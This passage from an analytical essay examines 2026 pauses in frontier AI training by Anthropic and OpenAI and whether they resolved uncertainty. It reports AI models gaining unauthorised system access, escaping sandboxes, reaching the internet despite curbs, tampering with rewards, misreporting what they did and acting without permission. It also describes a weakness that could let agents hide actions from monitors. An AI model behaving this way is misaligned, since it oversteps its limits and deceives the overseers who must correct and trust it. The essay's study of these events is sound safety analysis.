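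Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed several pauses. The company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside companies' cybersecurity tests, and it had stopped such tests on unreleased models. It had also stopped training on the riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks, probably including the days when it was publicly saying that it did not need to slow down.

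During these halts, Anthropic searched records of its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to reach outside systems. It did find that models had exploited badly configured sandboxes, though without harming anything outside them. The company built a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, gave outside testers a list of precautions, and then let the tests resume. Most of the training resumed too, while some high-risk tasks waited for a human reviewer or a better monitor.

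Anthropic resumed because it had better containment, before it had fully established why its models behaved as they did. Its early view was that the models had explained away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and had pursued a narrow goal recklessly. Resuming may have been reasonable, since outside tests also provide information, and a long halt would have kept Anthropic from learning what the next model might do.

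An earlier halt at Anthropic is closer to the economists' idea of waiting to learn. By the spring of 2026, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and some of the tasks rewarded models for cheating. In April it froze all changes to its tasks for about a month and inspected them. It flagged more than 10 percent as faulty and returned those to training only after repairing them. The inspection could find a task sound or faulty, and what Anthropic did with the task depended on the result.

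The freeze did not prevent the incidents that came to light in July, but Anthropic suspects the freeze prevented worse ones. To see what might have happened without such checks, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, tampered with its own rewards, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several models Anthropic had released, behaved much less badly.

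No other pause on record has evidence this close to a comparison with what would have happened without it. But training a model on 80 selected bad tasks exaggerates the effect of training on a mixture in which roughly one task in ten is faulty. The experiment shows that such tasks can do serious harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm the freeze prevented.

In November, Anthropic announced a further delay, postponing pretraining of its next model by six weeks, a length chosen in advance. The company said it made this decision independently of any safety incidents, as TechCrunch reported and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, repeats. If so, the delay is poor evidence that a warning shot can slow a race, although it came a few months after the summer's attacks.

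### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot during training. OpenAI had argued that the training was safe on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls". Monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert.

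OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would end the pause only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

Of all the AI pauses, OpenAI's 11-day pause had the clearest conditions for ending. To search for weaknesses, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to escape from its research environments, and some succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that these agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after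 security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in a widely used data compression program, so fixing it also protected other companies.

OpenAI repaired what it found and resumed training on 1 October. It claimed only that the agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Each repaired flaw leaves one fewer route out, but a search that turns up many flaws in eleven days has probably not found them all. The rate at which new flaws were still turning up at the end of the search would help to show whether many remained.

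Outsiders could not check the decision when OpenAI made it. The company gave its account on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

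The pause nevertheless gave up little in the worked example's terms. If a year's wait loses 10 units of a safe system's benefit, eleven days lose about 0.3, so the pause was worthwhile if the repairs removed about half of 1 percent of the danger. The calculation gives no special weight to the ground OpenAI lost to its rivals, which mattered to the company. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's leaders said that the pause had hurt its competitive position and that they had accepted this without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

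### A release that OpenAI withheld

Late in September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the decision was separate from the training pause.

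Here the decision followed the evidence closely. The new model scored worse than a comparison model in tests run before customers had access, and OpenAI had the option of not releasing it. The tests resolved uncertainty about one model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, thezvi reports, and it largely was. Companies often withhold products that their own tests show to be worse than the current version.

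OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months. In the meantime customers still had the original Astra, and in October they got GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold. So they went without one version's improvements for a few weeks, a very small loss compared with the benefits of AI as a whole.

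But the decision came after the frontier training. OpenAI had already created the model and run it inside the company, and it planned to use the same base model for further training. Withholding a release protects the public from a model that misbehaves in ordinary use, but it does much less about a model that might escape from the laboratory, which is why OpenAI now wants evidence earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September during the pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this a goal it is working towards, and it resumed its own training three days after publishing the paper.

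### Calls for a longer delay

People inside and outside the companies have asked for pauses longer than any of these. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response.

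The pause proposed in the letter was meant to produce rules, much as the gain-of-function pause produced a review procedure. Six months might have been enough to write a protocol, but the signatories did not say what finding would justify a longer wait or an earlier restart. Amodei's complaint that nobody in 2023 knew how to use the time is a stronger objection to a pause for research than to one for writing rules.

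In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked for pacing tools, which must exist before any long coordinated pause. They wanted to learn more about governments and companies than about models, because nobody can find out by pausing alone whether participants could check on one another. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders had signed and that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing as soon as possible.

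Amodei's request for an extra year or two has the most ambitious aim, since he expects researchers to make large advances in alignment in that time. One year is about 33 times as long as OpenAI's September pause. Companies mostly used the short pauses to find and fix specific faults, and engineers can often see the results of that work within days. No company pause has lasted long enough to show how quickly researchers could find out why a model deceives people, or whether a method that aligns today's models will also align much stronger ones.

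The companies' own reports suggest that it could be slow. Anthropic writes that monitoring models and stopping them from cheating in training both become harder as models advance. OpenAI has found the same about monitoring, according to InfoCom. This is a reason to want more time before the next model, but also to expect some of what researchers learn during a pause to lose its value afterwards. In Gan's model, that loss of value is one of the two conditions that together favour pausing later.

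InfoCom gives more detail on the capability thresholds that OpenAI's leaders have proposed. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants evidence about whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from some newer techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. A developer close to a threshold would have an incentive to choose a flattering measurement, as the developer in the dispute over time horizons would.

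### Comparing the pauses

| Pause | Length | Question at the start | What people found | Reason for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974–75 | 7 months | Could altered bacteria spread disease? | Ways to contain the bacteria, but little about the hazard | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | 38 months | How likely is a pandemic from a laboratory? | Which experiments are riskier, but no reliable probability | The government adopted a review procedure |
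| Changes to Anthropic's training tasks, April 2026 | About a month | Which tasks reward cheating? | Faults in over 10 percent of tasks | Anthropic repaired and rechecked the tasks |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | How capable is Astra, and can OpenAI contain it? | Astra is Critical but behaved better in tests than Sol | New security requirements were in place |
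| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and riskier training, summer 2026 | Several weeks for the training | Where had containment failed? | Badly configured sandboxes, but no full explanation of the models' behaviour | Better monitoring, with some tasks still on hold |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | 11 days | Is the gap closed, and are there others? | Several unknown flaws | OpenAI repaired the flaws |
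| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Cancelled, with a successor after about seven weeks | Is it as well aligned as its predecessor? | More deception and more unauthorised action | OpenAI trained a better successor |

In nearly every row, people restarted because they had added protection. Only the April freeze and the cancelled release depended mainly on information about what the developer already had, and in those two cases the choice most plainly depended on the results. The other pauses were not necessarily failures, because in models of safety research, protection can justify waiting even when nobody learns anything. But most of the record only weakly supports the claim that pauses resolve uncertainty about how dangerous AI is.

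The record also contains little evidence of what would have happened without a pause. OpenAI could have set agents to attack its systems while training continued, and it might have found the same flaws. A pause makes such work more urgent, frees staff for it, and keeps an unsafe system from running in the meantime, but the published accounts do not separate these effects. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 bad tasks makes the April freeze a partial exception.

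The record has only seven cases, from two fields with different dangers. The biologists of 1974 worked mainly with one organism, in a small community that largely policed itself, and no large company had a product to release. The virologists depended on funding that the government could withhold. AI developers are not constrained by a small, self-policing community or by dependence on government funding. Each of the 2026 pauses covered only one company, so none tested what happens when every laboratory stops.

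The AI cases also come mainly from the companies' own accounts. A company that pauses and finds a fault can publicize its caution, while one that pauses and finds nothing, or carries on after a bad result, has less reason to publish. The published cases therefore probably overstate how often waiting reveals something useful. They may also understate how often companies stop without announcing it, as Anthropic did in April, months before it publicly described the freeze.

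How a pause ended affects how much we can learn from it. Asilomar met when Berg and his colleagues had said it should, whether or not anyone had measured the hazard by then. The gain-of-function pause ended with a policy document. Anthropic fixed the length of its pretraining delay at the outset, so a restart in January will not by itself show that its researchers found what they needed. If they find a new danger in the sixth week, the length of the delay should change. A delay that no finding would change can still provide protection, but it has no quasi-option value.

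OpenAI came closer to the economists' model in September, when it stated its conditions before it had the results. But OpenAI itself wrote the conditions, ran the tests and judged that it had passed. Nobody outside the company knows how bad a result would have had to be for the pause to continue. No frontier developer has yet published such a threshold, paused, failed to meet it, and kept waiting.
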